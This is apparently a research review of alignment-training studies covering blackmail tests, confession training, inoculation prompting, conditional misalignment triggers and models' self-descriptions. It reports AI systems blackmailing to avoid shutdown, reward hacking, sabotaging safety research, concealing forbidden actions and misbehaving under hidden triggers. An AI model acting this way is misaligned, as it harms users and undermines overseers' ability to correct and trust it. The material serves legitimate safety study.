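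They began by generating tens of thousands of scenarios built like the tests, then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This trained the act and very little else, and it barely helped even though the scenarios were near-copies of the test. Choosing transcripts by their scores from the model Anthropic used to predict human preferences worked even less well, apparently because those scores were a poor guide to how an AI should behave in such situations.

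The researchers then generated new answers with an added instruction, such as one describing the AI as deeply opposed to deception, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still refused to misbehave, but it now used more of its answer to explain why. Finally, they tried a quite different set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant, which has no tools and nothing to gain, gives advice.

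| Further training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Average misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, assistant behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, assistant also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

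The advice used about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of near-copies and worked just as well. It also generalised better: on a broader automated assessment of Claude's conduct, the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour. Anthropic had trained one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the near-copies. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, so testing only for blackmail would have given a developer a badly misleading picture of its behaviour.

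The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing it, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training. This supports the idea that a model learns more from the reasons for an act than from the act alone. But the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the rewriting could also have changed what the assistant advised, and the instructions behind the better near-copies described a character as well as prompting an explanation. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation addressed to the user, and the training examples contained no private chain of thought.

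In a transcript from after the advice training, the model considers blackmailing Kyle and rejects the idea. It decides that a goal of serving American interests does not justify any means, and adds that any AI willing to save itself through blackmail would be "exactly the kind of AI that *should* be shut down". The model is linking an act to a kind of system, which a strict separation of the two would discourage. It makes this link before acting, as a reason to refrain, just as Bryan and colleagues' participants read "please don't be a cheater" before they had a chance to cheat.

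Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, none of which covered the situations in the tests. Together these cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. About 12,000 of the stories showed characters with good mental health, who set boundaries, stayed calm in difficult conversations and kept their self-criticism under control. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether a model can be trained to take responsibility for its acts without harsh self-criticism, but Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AI systems would have worked as well.

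A model can learn such a description without adopting it. After this training, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed a gap. In labelling theory's terms, the models had learned the label without fully accepting it.

A description can nevertheless affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, and then on examples of good conduct. Two models trained on identical examples could learn different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed.

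### How far character training carries

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the documents survived reinforcement learning, but they tested this with harmlessness training, which they expected to reduce misconduct anyway. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. A model trained on documents about misaligned AI systems behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. More realistic tests, of chat and of work as an agent, showed no such effect, and a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did not score substantially differently on them.

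These results weaken any general claim that a model becomes what it reads about itself, but they don't refute Anthropic's results, because OpenAI calls them early and they concern different documents and a different model. They are also mildly reassuring about the effect on models of newspaper reports that a chatbot helped a stalker, since later training may remove much of what a model learns from such reports.

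Anthropic's researchers have also become less optimistic. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote on behalf of the company's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then the team had spent much of its time investigating misconduct by Claude and other systems, including attacks on real organisations' computers and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey based this judgment on experience rather than one experiment, but he was well placed to make it. It also fits the limits Kutasov and colleagues set on their work. They had tested three kinds of temptation and a finite list of other failures, and they did not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

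Training aimed at particular acts sometimes carries over to new settings, even if character training often does not. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. Each attempt trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip. The best methods also improved scores on a test that the agents had not optimised for, in audits that ran over several turns of conversation, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents searched for methods that improved several tests at once, which may have favoured those with broad effects. These results make it hard to maintain that a developer has to begin with character. Kutasov and colleagues showed only that imitating good behaviour in one kind of scenario, without much explanation,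 is a poor way to get good behaviour in others.

### Scoring the confession separately from the act

Lindsey's mention of cover-ups raises a problem for making a model answer for its acts. If training penalises a model for admitting a fault, it will favour concealment. Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way round this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After the model has answered, it receives a further request to report whether it followed its instructions, in letter and in spirit, and where it fell short. A scorer then rates this confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits changes the score of its original answer.

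An invented example shows why the separation matters. Suppose a coding task is so hard that honest work scores 0.3 on average, while a trick that fools the automatic test scores 1. A truthful confession scores 1. A false one scores 0 if the scorer detects it and 1 if not, and the scorer detects half of them. A model that has used the trick can then expect 1 for admitting it and 0.5 for denying it, so training favours the admission. Now suppose the developers take 0.8 off the answer's score whenever the model admits to cheating. Cheating and confessing then yields 1.2 in total, while cheating and denying it yields 1.5, so training favours the lie.

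Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, including inventing facts, disobeying instructions and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend). On average across these tests, the model misbehaved and then failed to admit it in only 4.4% of cases. It often confessed to faults that it had hidden in its main answer. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, so much of the honesty was present before training.

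The invented figures also show the method's limit. Even with separate scoring, the trick earns 1 and honest work earns 0.3, so the model keeps learning to cheat, although it admits to cheating when asked. Confessions tell developers and users about misconduct so they can act on it, but don't remove its cause. A model also can't confess to an error it hasn't recognised.

Of the training methods here, this one separates the act from the response to it most strictly, but it doesn't excuse the act. The boy who says he only borrowed the car is redescribing what he did, whereas an honest confession has to describe it accurately. Braithwaite's conferences also depend on the offender admitting the act, although there the admission leads to an apology and some repair. The result is mixed evidence about character. Someone who cheats and then admits it is more honest than someone who cheats and lies,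 but few of us would consider a person who did this every day trustworthy.

### Whether a model should have the shape of a person

The arguments from Hume onwards all assume that the thing behind the acts is enough like a person for ideas such as ownership and repentance to help. In *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, Boaz Barak (2026) doubts that developers should try to make a model that much like a person. Barak works on alignment at OpenAI and took part in the research on confessions, but he was giving his personal opinion. He admires much of the constitution and agrees that models can learn a good deal from the many examples of good human behaviour in their training data. But he objects that a model's situation is very unlike a person's. Copies of a model work at the same time without sharing memories, and many exist only long enough to finish one small part of a job, without ever learning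 what the whole job was.

This is a serious difficulty for the idea that a model should answer for its acts. Becker's deviant career and Braithwaite's reintegration both take place over years, in one person's life, among people who remember what that person did. A copy of the chatbot that handles one request about email and then stops has no such career, and only the developers can see the pattern across a million conversations. Barak also notes that because a model knows so little about how people are using it, its own behaviour is not the only safeguard, and perhaps not the main one. For instance, a company might notice that one user had asked about the same person's accounts forty times, when no single copy of the model could.

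*I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a further doubt about how heavy reinforcement learning affects a character. People acquire their traits by living among other people, but a model trained heavily on problems with checkable answers is shaped very differently, so the character it writes may not resemble a human with the same apparent traits. The essay is mainly concerned with systems that reason better than any human writer, because a model's knowledge of human characters may be a poor guide to how such systems would behave. If this doubt is justified, we can't rely on the usual inference that one considerate act shows a considerate nature.

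Barak would give more weight to rules. He thinks they have an important advantage that Askell and colleagues overlook, because people can debate rules, decide on them, and then all follow them, including those who disagreed. OpenAI publishes its rules for ChatGPT in a document called the Model Spec and records changes to it. Barak wants models to use moral intuition and common sense much as judges do, to interpret the rules in unforeseen cases, not to make up their own. He still considers character valuable, especially in new situations.

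A rule lets developers condemn an act without judging the character of whoever committed it. A court can fine a driver for speeding whatever her character, and a rule against helping people break into other people's accounts could apply to the chatbot in the same way. Becker would then ask who made the rule and against whom they enforced it, and a public record of changes at least helps answer the first question. But developers have to train the model to follow the rule, and Askell and colleagues' warning about the rule on professional help applies here. The model may learn something about its character from the rules it follows, whatever the developers intended.

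The two approaches may differ less in practice than the documents suggest. Barak put the same test questions to ChatGPT and Claude for a lecture and found their answers more alike than different. In one exception, ChatGPT agreed to make fun of a short, balding computer science professor, which OpenAI's rules allow.

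## Whether declaring an act acceptable changes what the model learns from it

ChatGPT's joke about the professor would have been a violation under stricter rules than OpenAI's. For Becker too, whether an act counts as a violation can change while the act stays the same. Developers can test something close to this on a language model by keeping the training answers word for word the same, changing only the requests, and checking whether the model learns something different.

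### The same code, requested for a class

The insecure-code study made this kind of comparison with its teaching examples, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail. The insecure code was the same as in the main dataset, but here the user asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as preparing examples for a course on secure programming. The wording of the request varied between examples. Training on these examples caused no broad misalignment, at least on the questions the study used. Betley and colleagues suggested that this was because such requests give no reason to think the assistant has bad intentions.

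This is good evidence that a model learns from more than the text of an answer, but weaker evidence for Becker's theory. Only the village's response changed in the Trobriand case, whereas the teaching request also changes what the assistant is doing. A programmer who delivers a flawed program without mentioning the flaw deceives the customer, while one who writes the same program for a lesson supplies what the customer ordered. The permission also comes before the act, whereas Becker's label comes after it. The difference between the two datasets could therefore be due to the permission, the absence of deceit, or the request making the answer predictable.

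### Requesting the fault during training

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea to training data that developers want to use but can't easily clean. Suppose a company has thousands of worked programming problems, and many of the solutions cheat by storing the expected answer to the one test they have to pass. They still teach the model a lot about programming, and rewriting them all would be expensive. So the company adds an instruction to every training request, asking for code that passes the given test and fails on everything else, and fine-tunes the model to imitate the unchanged solutions. It then removes the instruction before releasing the model. The company hopes the model has learned to program in general but to cheat only on request.

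Two teams developed the method independently and published it in October 2025 under the same short title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began with a harmless case, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After training without an added instruction, the model carried both habits over to unrelated conversations. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

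They then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The instruction greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it even without the instruction.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on four faults: writing programming solutions that cheat, agreeing with users who are wrong, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and writing abusive replies on a debating forum. The method reduced the fault in every setting. In one programming experiment, all of the training solutions cheated, yet with two of the four instructions tested, a small model solved more problems properly after training than before. Instructions unrelated to cheating, such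 as one forbidding the programming language C#, worked much worse.

Tan and colleagues' result is hard to explain if permission is what protects the model, because their instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", doesn't permit anything. The instruction is much more like a master status, stated at the start of every training example. A simple reading of labelling theory predicts that this label would make the model worse, but the model behaved better once the label was removed.

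Tan and colleagues attribute this to how surprising each answer is to the model. Imitation training reduces −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example answer. Suppose a model would write an insecure answer 2% of the time. Training on that answer starts with a loss of 3.9, and the weights must change a good deal to reduce it. If an instruction has raised the probability to 90%, the loss starts at 0.1, and the model has little left to learn. An instruction to be evil can raise the probability as well as a permission can.

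Several results support this explanation. Tan and colleagues tested a placebo instruction that closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention errors in the code, and it gave no protection. They also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, though a similar test with a character who writes in capitals was less successful. Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that most strongly produced a fault before training tended to protect best against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The fifth case fits the explanation less well, because none of the instructions made that model cheat before training, yet some of them protected it well.

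In the forum discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project describes a similar change of mind. The original theory was that the instruction keeps the model obedient, because cheating on request is following instructions. The commenter now thinks the method works by prompting the model to behave worse than the training data, so that training does not strengthen a cheating persona. On this view, permission helps only because it makes the bad answer more likely before the model is trained on it.

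### Cheating in Anthropic's production training

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the most realistic test in November 2025, in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They studied models that learned reward hacking, or getting high scores by cheating, through reinforcement learning in a realistic training pipeline. The models also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests, including the sabotage of safety research that Marks and colleagues mention.

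Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, safety training on chat-like requests, removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the effect remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent. The second, inoculation prompting, used wording that allowed the cheating during training, and it cut the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%.

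MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that the models had learned from their pre-training text to associate this sort of cheating with being misaligned in general, and that permitting the cheating interrupts the association. This comes close to Becker's claim, because the cheating is the same and only the rule has changed. It also suggests that developers should tell a model the truth about its situation: training tasks have flaws, and exploiting them is compatible with good values. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used the technique in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup safeguard for Claude Mythos Preview.

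General wording worked well in Anthropic's experiment, whereas Wichers and colleagues got their best results from instructions that described the exact form of cheating. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* connects this difference to the type of training. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it wrote while the instruction was present, so even vague wording has already made those answers fairly likely. Imitation training often uses answers from elsewhere, and a general permission to cheat may do little to make a particular trick predictable. Consistent with this, when MacDiarmid and colleagues added the permission to finished transcripts and trained a model to imitate them, the model still became misaligned, especially in the agent tests.

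### Misbehaviour that returns with its context

Dubiński and colleagues, including Betley and others from the original insecure-code study, later found that its questions had been too easy to pass. They put the same questions into prompts that resembled the training data. Some asked for the answer in a programming format, and others mentioned teaching. They tested models trained on the teaching dataset and models in which harmless chat seemed to have prevented or cured emergent misalignment.

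| Training | Model | Misaligned answers to standard questions | Misaligned answers when the prompt resembles the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |
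| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.3% |

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning that the model misbehaves broadly, but only when a prompt shares some feature with the training data. The mixed data gave the most worrying results. One version of GPT-4.1 would have passed a test that used only the standard questions, yet it gave misaligned answers over 40% of the time when the same questions came in a programming format. Some misalignment appeared in that format even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data. This is a reason to retest the harmless examples that worked well for Kaczér and colleagues.

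After training on the teaching dataset, GPT-4.1 was still noticeably misaligned despite the permission, while GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment. Versions of GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the teaching prompt, so the prompt alone was not enough to cause the misalignment. The original conclusion was therefore too strong for GPT-4.1 but roughly right for GPT-4o.

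Inoculation prompting also did not fully prevent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" instruction. The model behaved well on the standard questions, but under some system prompts up to 31% of its answers were misaligned. Harmless prompts, including ones asking the model to be truthful or direct, also produced misaligned answers, but not in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

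In another experiment, a few training examples contained answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model later claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used the same unusual formatting as those examples. Training with an instruction to adopt unexpected characters when role-playing mostly prevented this, as long as the finished model had no system prompt. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters could also bring the persona back. The results varied a good deal, however. With a different inoculation instruction, the persona disappeared in every training run and returned only when the system prompt was very similar to that instruction.

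Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning both shifts a model's behaviour everywhere and teaches it behaviour tied to particular contexts. The original insecure-code models already showed both effects. In GPT-4o, which was trained without any of the remedies, the share of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when prompts evoked programming. The remedies remove most of the general shift. They remove less of the context-specific behaviour but often reduce it, so they may still be worth using.

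Anthropic's use of the method may be safer than these experiments suggest. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so. When they later restored the instruction, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% after training on answers that included written reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without it. The reasoning may help by stating an innocent motive, such as that the user wants a wrong answer. But the rate was still only 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning from those answers, so the stated motive can't explain the whole drop.

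Anthropic's training had both features, since its models wrote the answers they learned from and reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning itself.

### How much any fixed sentence would do

If every training example begins with the same instruction, the model may learn to behave in the trained way when that instruction is present, regardless of what it means. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, and it may explain part of the effect.

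A small invented model shows how this differs from inoculation. Let e be the tendency to misbehave that the added text produces before training, g the tendency the model learns for all situations, and c the tendency it learns only for situations where the text is present:

tendency with the text = e + g + c

tendency without the text = g

Training starts with g and c at 0 and has to raise the first tendency to 1. If it changes g and c at the same rate, each ends up at (1 − e) ÷ 2. With no added text, g would have to reach 1. A fixed sentence about the planet Venus has an e of 0, so g ends up at 0.5, and the misbehaviour appears to halve even though the sentence is unrelated to it. The same sentence would also halve any good habit in the data. An instruction requesting the misbehaviour might have an e of 0.9, which would leave g at only 0.05.

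Riché and Warncke looked for this effect in seven experimental settings, most of them based on the two original papers. Irrelevant sentences suppressed some traits, and one significantly reduced emergent misalignment in the insecure-code setting. But in the setting with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant sentences made the trained habits spread further.

Riché and Warncke also rephrased the inoculation instruction in thousands of ways, so that the model could not rely on exact wording. This often restored the good habits that a fixed instruction had suppressed, but it usually brought back some of the bad ones too. With insecure code, rephrasing eliminated the instruction's protection. They conclude that conditionalization explains part of the results in at least some settings, but can't say how much. They mostly used weaker models and a single training run for each condition.

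Other evidence shows that the instruction's meaning also matters. Tan and colleagues' placebo was also a fixed text, but it failed. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that in three models with 6.9 billion weights, a strong inoculation instruction cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Instructions that requested the bad trait reduced misalignment more than placebos did. Some of the protection remained even when the instruction was present during testing, which conditionalization alone would not predict.

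*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) is the most literal attempt to teach a model where misbehaviour is acceptable. The researchers added a new token to a model's vocabulary to mark a special context. They first trained the model on documents about AI systems that may misbehave in this context, for the sake of safety research, and that behave well everywhere else. They then trained it on risky advice, with a system prompt placing it in the special context, and tested it without the token.

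The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same system prompts but not on the documents. Misalignment on broader tests fell from 41% to 17%. The second model had no protection, so the system prompt worked only because of what the first model had learned from the documents.

Even so, ordinary inoculation prompting did better against risky advice and about as well on the broader tests. The benefit did not appear reliably in a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and prompts similar to those in the harmful training brought some misalignment back.

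### Inoculation without a usable permission

Other researchers have tried to keep the benefit of inoculation without leaving behind an instruction that can trigger the bad behaviour. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to a model or removed. They train one adapter to produce only the bad trait, attach it to the model and freeze it. Then they train a second adapter on data that contains both the bad trait and something useful. The first adapter already supplies the bad trait, so the second has less of it to learn. They release the model with only the second adapter.

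The basic version of this method suppressed bad traits more strongly than inoculation prompting on average over nine settings, though the margin is uncertain. It also worked on hate speech, which safety-trained models refuse to produce on instruction, so an ordinary inoculation prompt can't elicit it. In three settings where inoculation prompting had left unexpected triggers, Riché and colleagues found none created by their basic adapter, and neither did an automated search for harmful prompts. The adapter's main drawback was that the model learned less of the useful behaviour. Variants that preserved more of that behaviour suppressed the bad trait less and left more triggers.

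These results count against the idea that permission is essential, because an adapter trained to misbehave contains no rule or description of the model's situation. A random adapter of the same size gave no protection, so the trait itself mattered. The method resembles Chen and colleagues' use of the evil vector during training. Neither method seems likely to work by presenting an act as acceptable.

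Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, kept the written instruction but also showed the model how to behave without it. Their method needs a small set of examples without the fault, about 5% of the data. These are repeated until they make up a quarter of the training, and paired with varied prompts that don't request the fault. The remaining examples all get the usual inoculation instruction.

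Across six settings, this stratified inoculation reduced misbehaviour under prompts that hadn't asked for it, and preserved more useful behaviour than ordinary inoculation did. It also reduced emergent misalignment in all three settings involving harmful advice. Developers have to choose the clean examples carefully, because including faulty ones among them increased misbehaviour considerably. Treating a clean example as faulty did little harm. The model still misbehaved when a prompt explicitly asked it to.

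Africa and Holmes wanted to prevent users from making that request. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary and taught the model its meaning from about a thousand pairs of answers, each with one answer that showed the bad trait and one that didn't. During the harmful training, they used only this token as the inoculation instruction. They then removed it from the released model so that no user could type it.

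Typing an English request for reckless sports advice made the Qwen version trained on such advice give misaligned answers to 32% of general questions after stratified inoculation, but only 0.1% after training with the token. Across the harmful-advice tests that could show a difference, the rates were 12% to 32% for stratified inoculation and at most 8% for the token. The token also worked against reward hacking, but one of the three models lost some of the useful behaviour.

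The method failed on sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with users, and on harassment. Qwen agreed with users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems 27.4% of the time, only slightly less than the 29.8% without inoculation. Nobody had to request this behaviour, so hiding the request could not prevent it. For harassment, the typed request was a plain instruction to be mean, and most models followed it, including two of the three without the harmful training.

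*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* also reports that inoculation rarely teaches a model to correct false statements, which it must do as well as stop agreeing with them. Penalties rarely teach this either.

### Whether the trait is gone, and what permission costs

Africa and Holmes tested whether their method had removed the bad trait or only hidden it. When they put the token back into a finished model, the trait returned. Conditional misalignment reports a similar result for written instructions. Declaring an act acceptable during training mostly ties the resulting trait to a context, and the methods differ in how easily someone can recreate that context. Inoculation adapters may come closer to preventing the model from learning the trait at all, because the weights that supplied it are removed before release. Searches have found few triggers for the trait, which is encouraging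 but can't rule out triggers that nobody tried.

Deleting a bad trait can also remove harmless habits learned in the same training. Africa and Holmes compared their token with GRAFT, a method that directs what the model learns from harmful examples into separate weights and then deletes those weights. GRAFT left less of the bad trait in almost every comparison. But the sports training also taught a harmless habit of adding historical background, and in Google's Gemma model this appeared in only 13% of answers after GRAFT, against 89% with the token. Africa and Holmes suggest that hiding a trait may be preferable to deleting it when a developer wants trusted users to have access to it, as with knowledge of how to attack computer systems.

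Permitting a wrongful act in training can make the model more willing to do it on request. Wichers and colleagues found this in two of the six models they tested. One of the two cheated more when asked to, and was also more likely to follow other kinds of harmful instructions. The researchers suggest adding training examples in which the model refuses such requests. Riché and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, permission can also lead a model to try more of the unwanted strategies and so give it more practice at them.

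The model may also keep doing the bad act. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models gave few misaligned answers to general questions but still wrote insecure code even without the instruction. If a company used this method on the email chatbot, the chatbot might give honest financial advice but still help people break into their former partners' accounts. It would then resemble one of Sykes and Matza's boys, who thinks well of himself but still takes other people's cars.

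The developers of that chatbot have little reason to permit the act, because they can recognise the harmful steps and leave out or penalise the answers that contain them. Permission is more useful for faults that the scorer misses, such as a way of cheating on a coding test. Training will reward that cheating whether or not the developers approve of it, but wording that permits it can still limit what else the model learns.

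## Whether a model's description of itself matches and drives its conduct

Comparing the chatbot to one of Sykes and Matza's boys assumes that the chatbot has something like an opinion of itself. Labelling theory depends on that opinion existing and affecting conduct, but most research on offenders did not measure self-image. Researchers can study self-image more easily in a language model, because they can question the model thousands of times and train it on a new description of itself.

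A model's description of itself is text, like the rest of its output. A model might call itself helpful because it internally classifies itself as good, or because its training data contain many AI systems that call themselves helpful.

### Tendencies that nobody described to the model

Shortly before releasing the insecure-code study, Betley and colleagues showed in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that a model can describe a tendency it has learned only from examples. They fine-tuned models to make risky decisions without ever telling them that the decisions were risky. When asked how it tends to choose between two lotteries, a model trained this way answered "Risk-seeking". Lindsey describes this result in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers call the ability behavioural self-awareness, a term that refers to accurate self-description and does not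 imply consciousness.

Lindsey thinks the result requires the model to have some access to its own internal workings. The persona selection model offers a simpler explanation. If training turns the Assistant into a gambler, the model will write a gambler's answer to a question about gambling. A follow-up by Plunkett and colleagues, which Lindsey also describes, is harder to explain this way. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make decisions using randomly generated weights for the features of each option. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Pre-training text is unlikely to contain a character with exactly those preferences.

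Neither explanation requires a general self-label. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that one very small adapter is enough to produce this kind of self-awareness, and that a single steering vector can reproduce the full effect. The patterns inside the model differed from one field to another, whereas a master status would affect a model's answers about itself whatever the subject.

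Training a model only on choices can also lead it to describe itself negatively. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models trained to make the choices of a depressed person went on to produce consistently negative language about themselves. The paper attributes this to a link between such language and the ability to predict what a depressed person will do. Nobody had labelled these models, whereas in Becker's account an act changes a person's self-image through other people's reactions to it.

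### Self-ratings that rise and fall with harm

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether a model's description of itself changes as its conduct gets worse and then better. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then tried to reverse the effect by training the same models on correct trivia answers or secure code.

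At each stage, they gave the models 320 prompts designed to provoke abuse, stereotyping or dangerous advice, and another model scored the answers for harm. They also had the models rate themselves in four ways. One indirect method told the model to answer an unrelated question in one language if the model was harmless and in another if it was harmful. The figures below are averages over the three model sizes and run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

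| Latest training | Harmfulness of answers | Model's rating of its own harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | near 0 |
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79. The self-ratings therefore contain real information, since a set of wrong trivia answers includes no statement that the model is harmful. But the same training changed both the answers and the self-ratings, so the figures would look the same if the self-ratings had no influence on anything. The 15 versions also come from three closely related models, so they are far from independent.

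The third row gives reason to doubt self-ratings as a check on whether a repair worked. Training on correct trivia cut the self-rating by 77% but harmfulness by only 39%. The largest model recovered well, with harmfulness falling to 0.18, but the two smaller ones rated themselves much better than their answers deserved. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because the harm score used only the worst of ten answers to each prompt, whereas the self-ratings were averages. Even so, one very bad answer in ten is a serious fault, and the self-ratings barely reflected it.

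### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a sharper mismatch. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on six harmful datasets: risky financial advice, bad medical advice, extreme sports advice, insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice. They then showed each model 150 pairs of descriptions of AI systems, varying which description came first, and asked which system it more closely resembled. One system in each pair was careful and challenged harmful stereotypes, while the other might, for example, regard gender equality as unnecessary.

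Models trained on the financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of runs. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned system every time. Yet the second group was about as harmful as the first. When the researchers asked 350 provocative questions ten times each, models in the first group gave at least one clearly harmful answer to 87% to 93% of the questions. In the second group, the figures were 65% for insecure code, 97% for security advice and 92% for legal advice. Weckauff and colleagues call the first group "coherent-persona" models and the second "inverted-persona" models.

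Another test showed each model one of its own answers alongside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. When its own answer was very harmful, the model trained on risky financial advice picked it 99% of the time, while the model trained on insecure code did so only 14% of the time. When its own answer was harmless, the insecure-code model picked it 97% of the time, and the financial model did no better than chance. Each pair contained one harmful and one harmless answer, so a model could produce this pattern without recognising its own writing, by choosing whichever answer fit its general description of itself. The test may therefore be better evidence that the models have a label for themselves than that they recognise their own answers.

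The researchers repeated both tests on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and the same split appeared in a weaker form.

| Harmful training data | Llama chose the misaligned description | Llama picked its own answer when that answer was very harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 95% | 90% |
| Extreme sports advice | 81% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 76% | 67% |
| Bad legal advice | 14% | 41% |
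| Bad security advice | 10% | 30% |
| Insecure code | 1% | 25% |

These results seem to contradict the previous study, in which models trained on insecure code rated themselves as more harmful. Part of the difference comes from how the question was asked. On a graded scale, Weckauff and colleagues' inverted models rated their own misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. Vaugrante and colleagues' insecure-code models rated their own harmfulness at a similar 0.36. A model that places itself a third of the way towards "misaligned" will still pick the aligned description when it must choose between two. The inverted models' self-descriptions had therefore shifted towards misalignment, though far less than their conduct had.

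Nobody knows what distinguishes the two groups of datasets. Bad legal advice produced the same pattern as insecure code, so the difference between code and advice doesn't fully explain it. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some data strengthen the traits that produce harmful answers without much affecting those that determine self-description. The models may also be staying in character, since a programmer who hides security holes from a customer would be unlikely to describe himself as untrustworthy. But the models rated themselves a third of the way towards misaligned, which a thorough liar presumably would not have done.

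### Separate directions for harm and self-description

Weckauff and colleagues also looked for a reason inside the models. From activations at every eighth layer, they calculated two directions for each model:

harm direction = average activations during harmful answers − average during harmless answers

self-description direction = average activations when the model rates itself misaligned − average when it rates itself aligned

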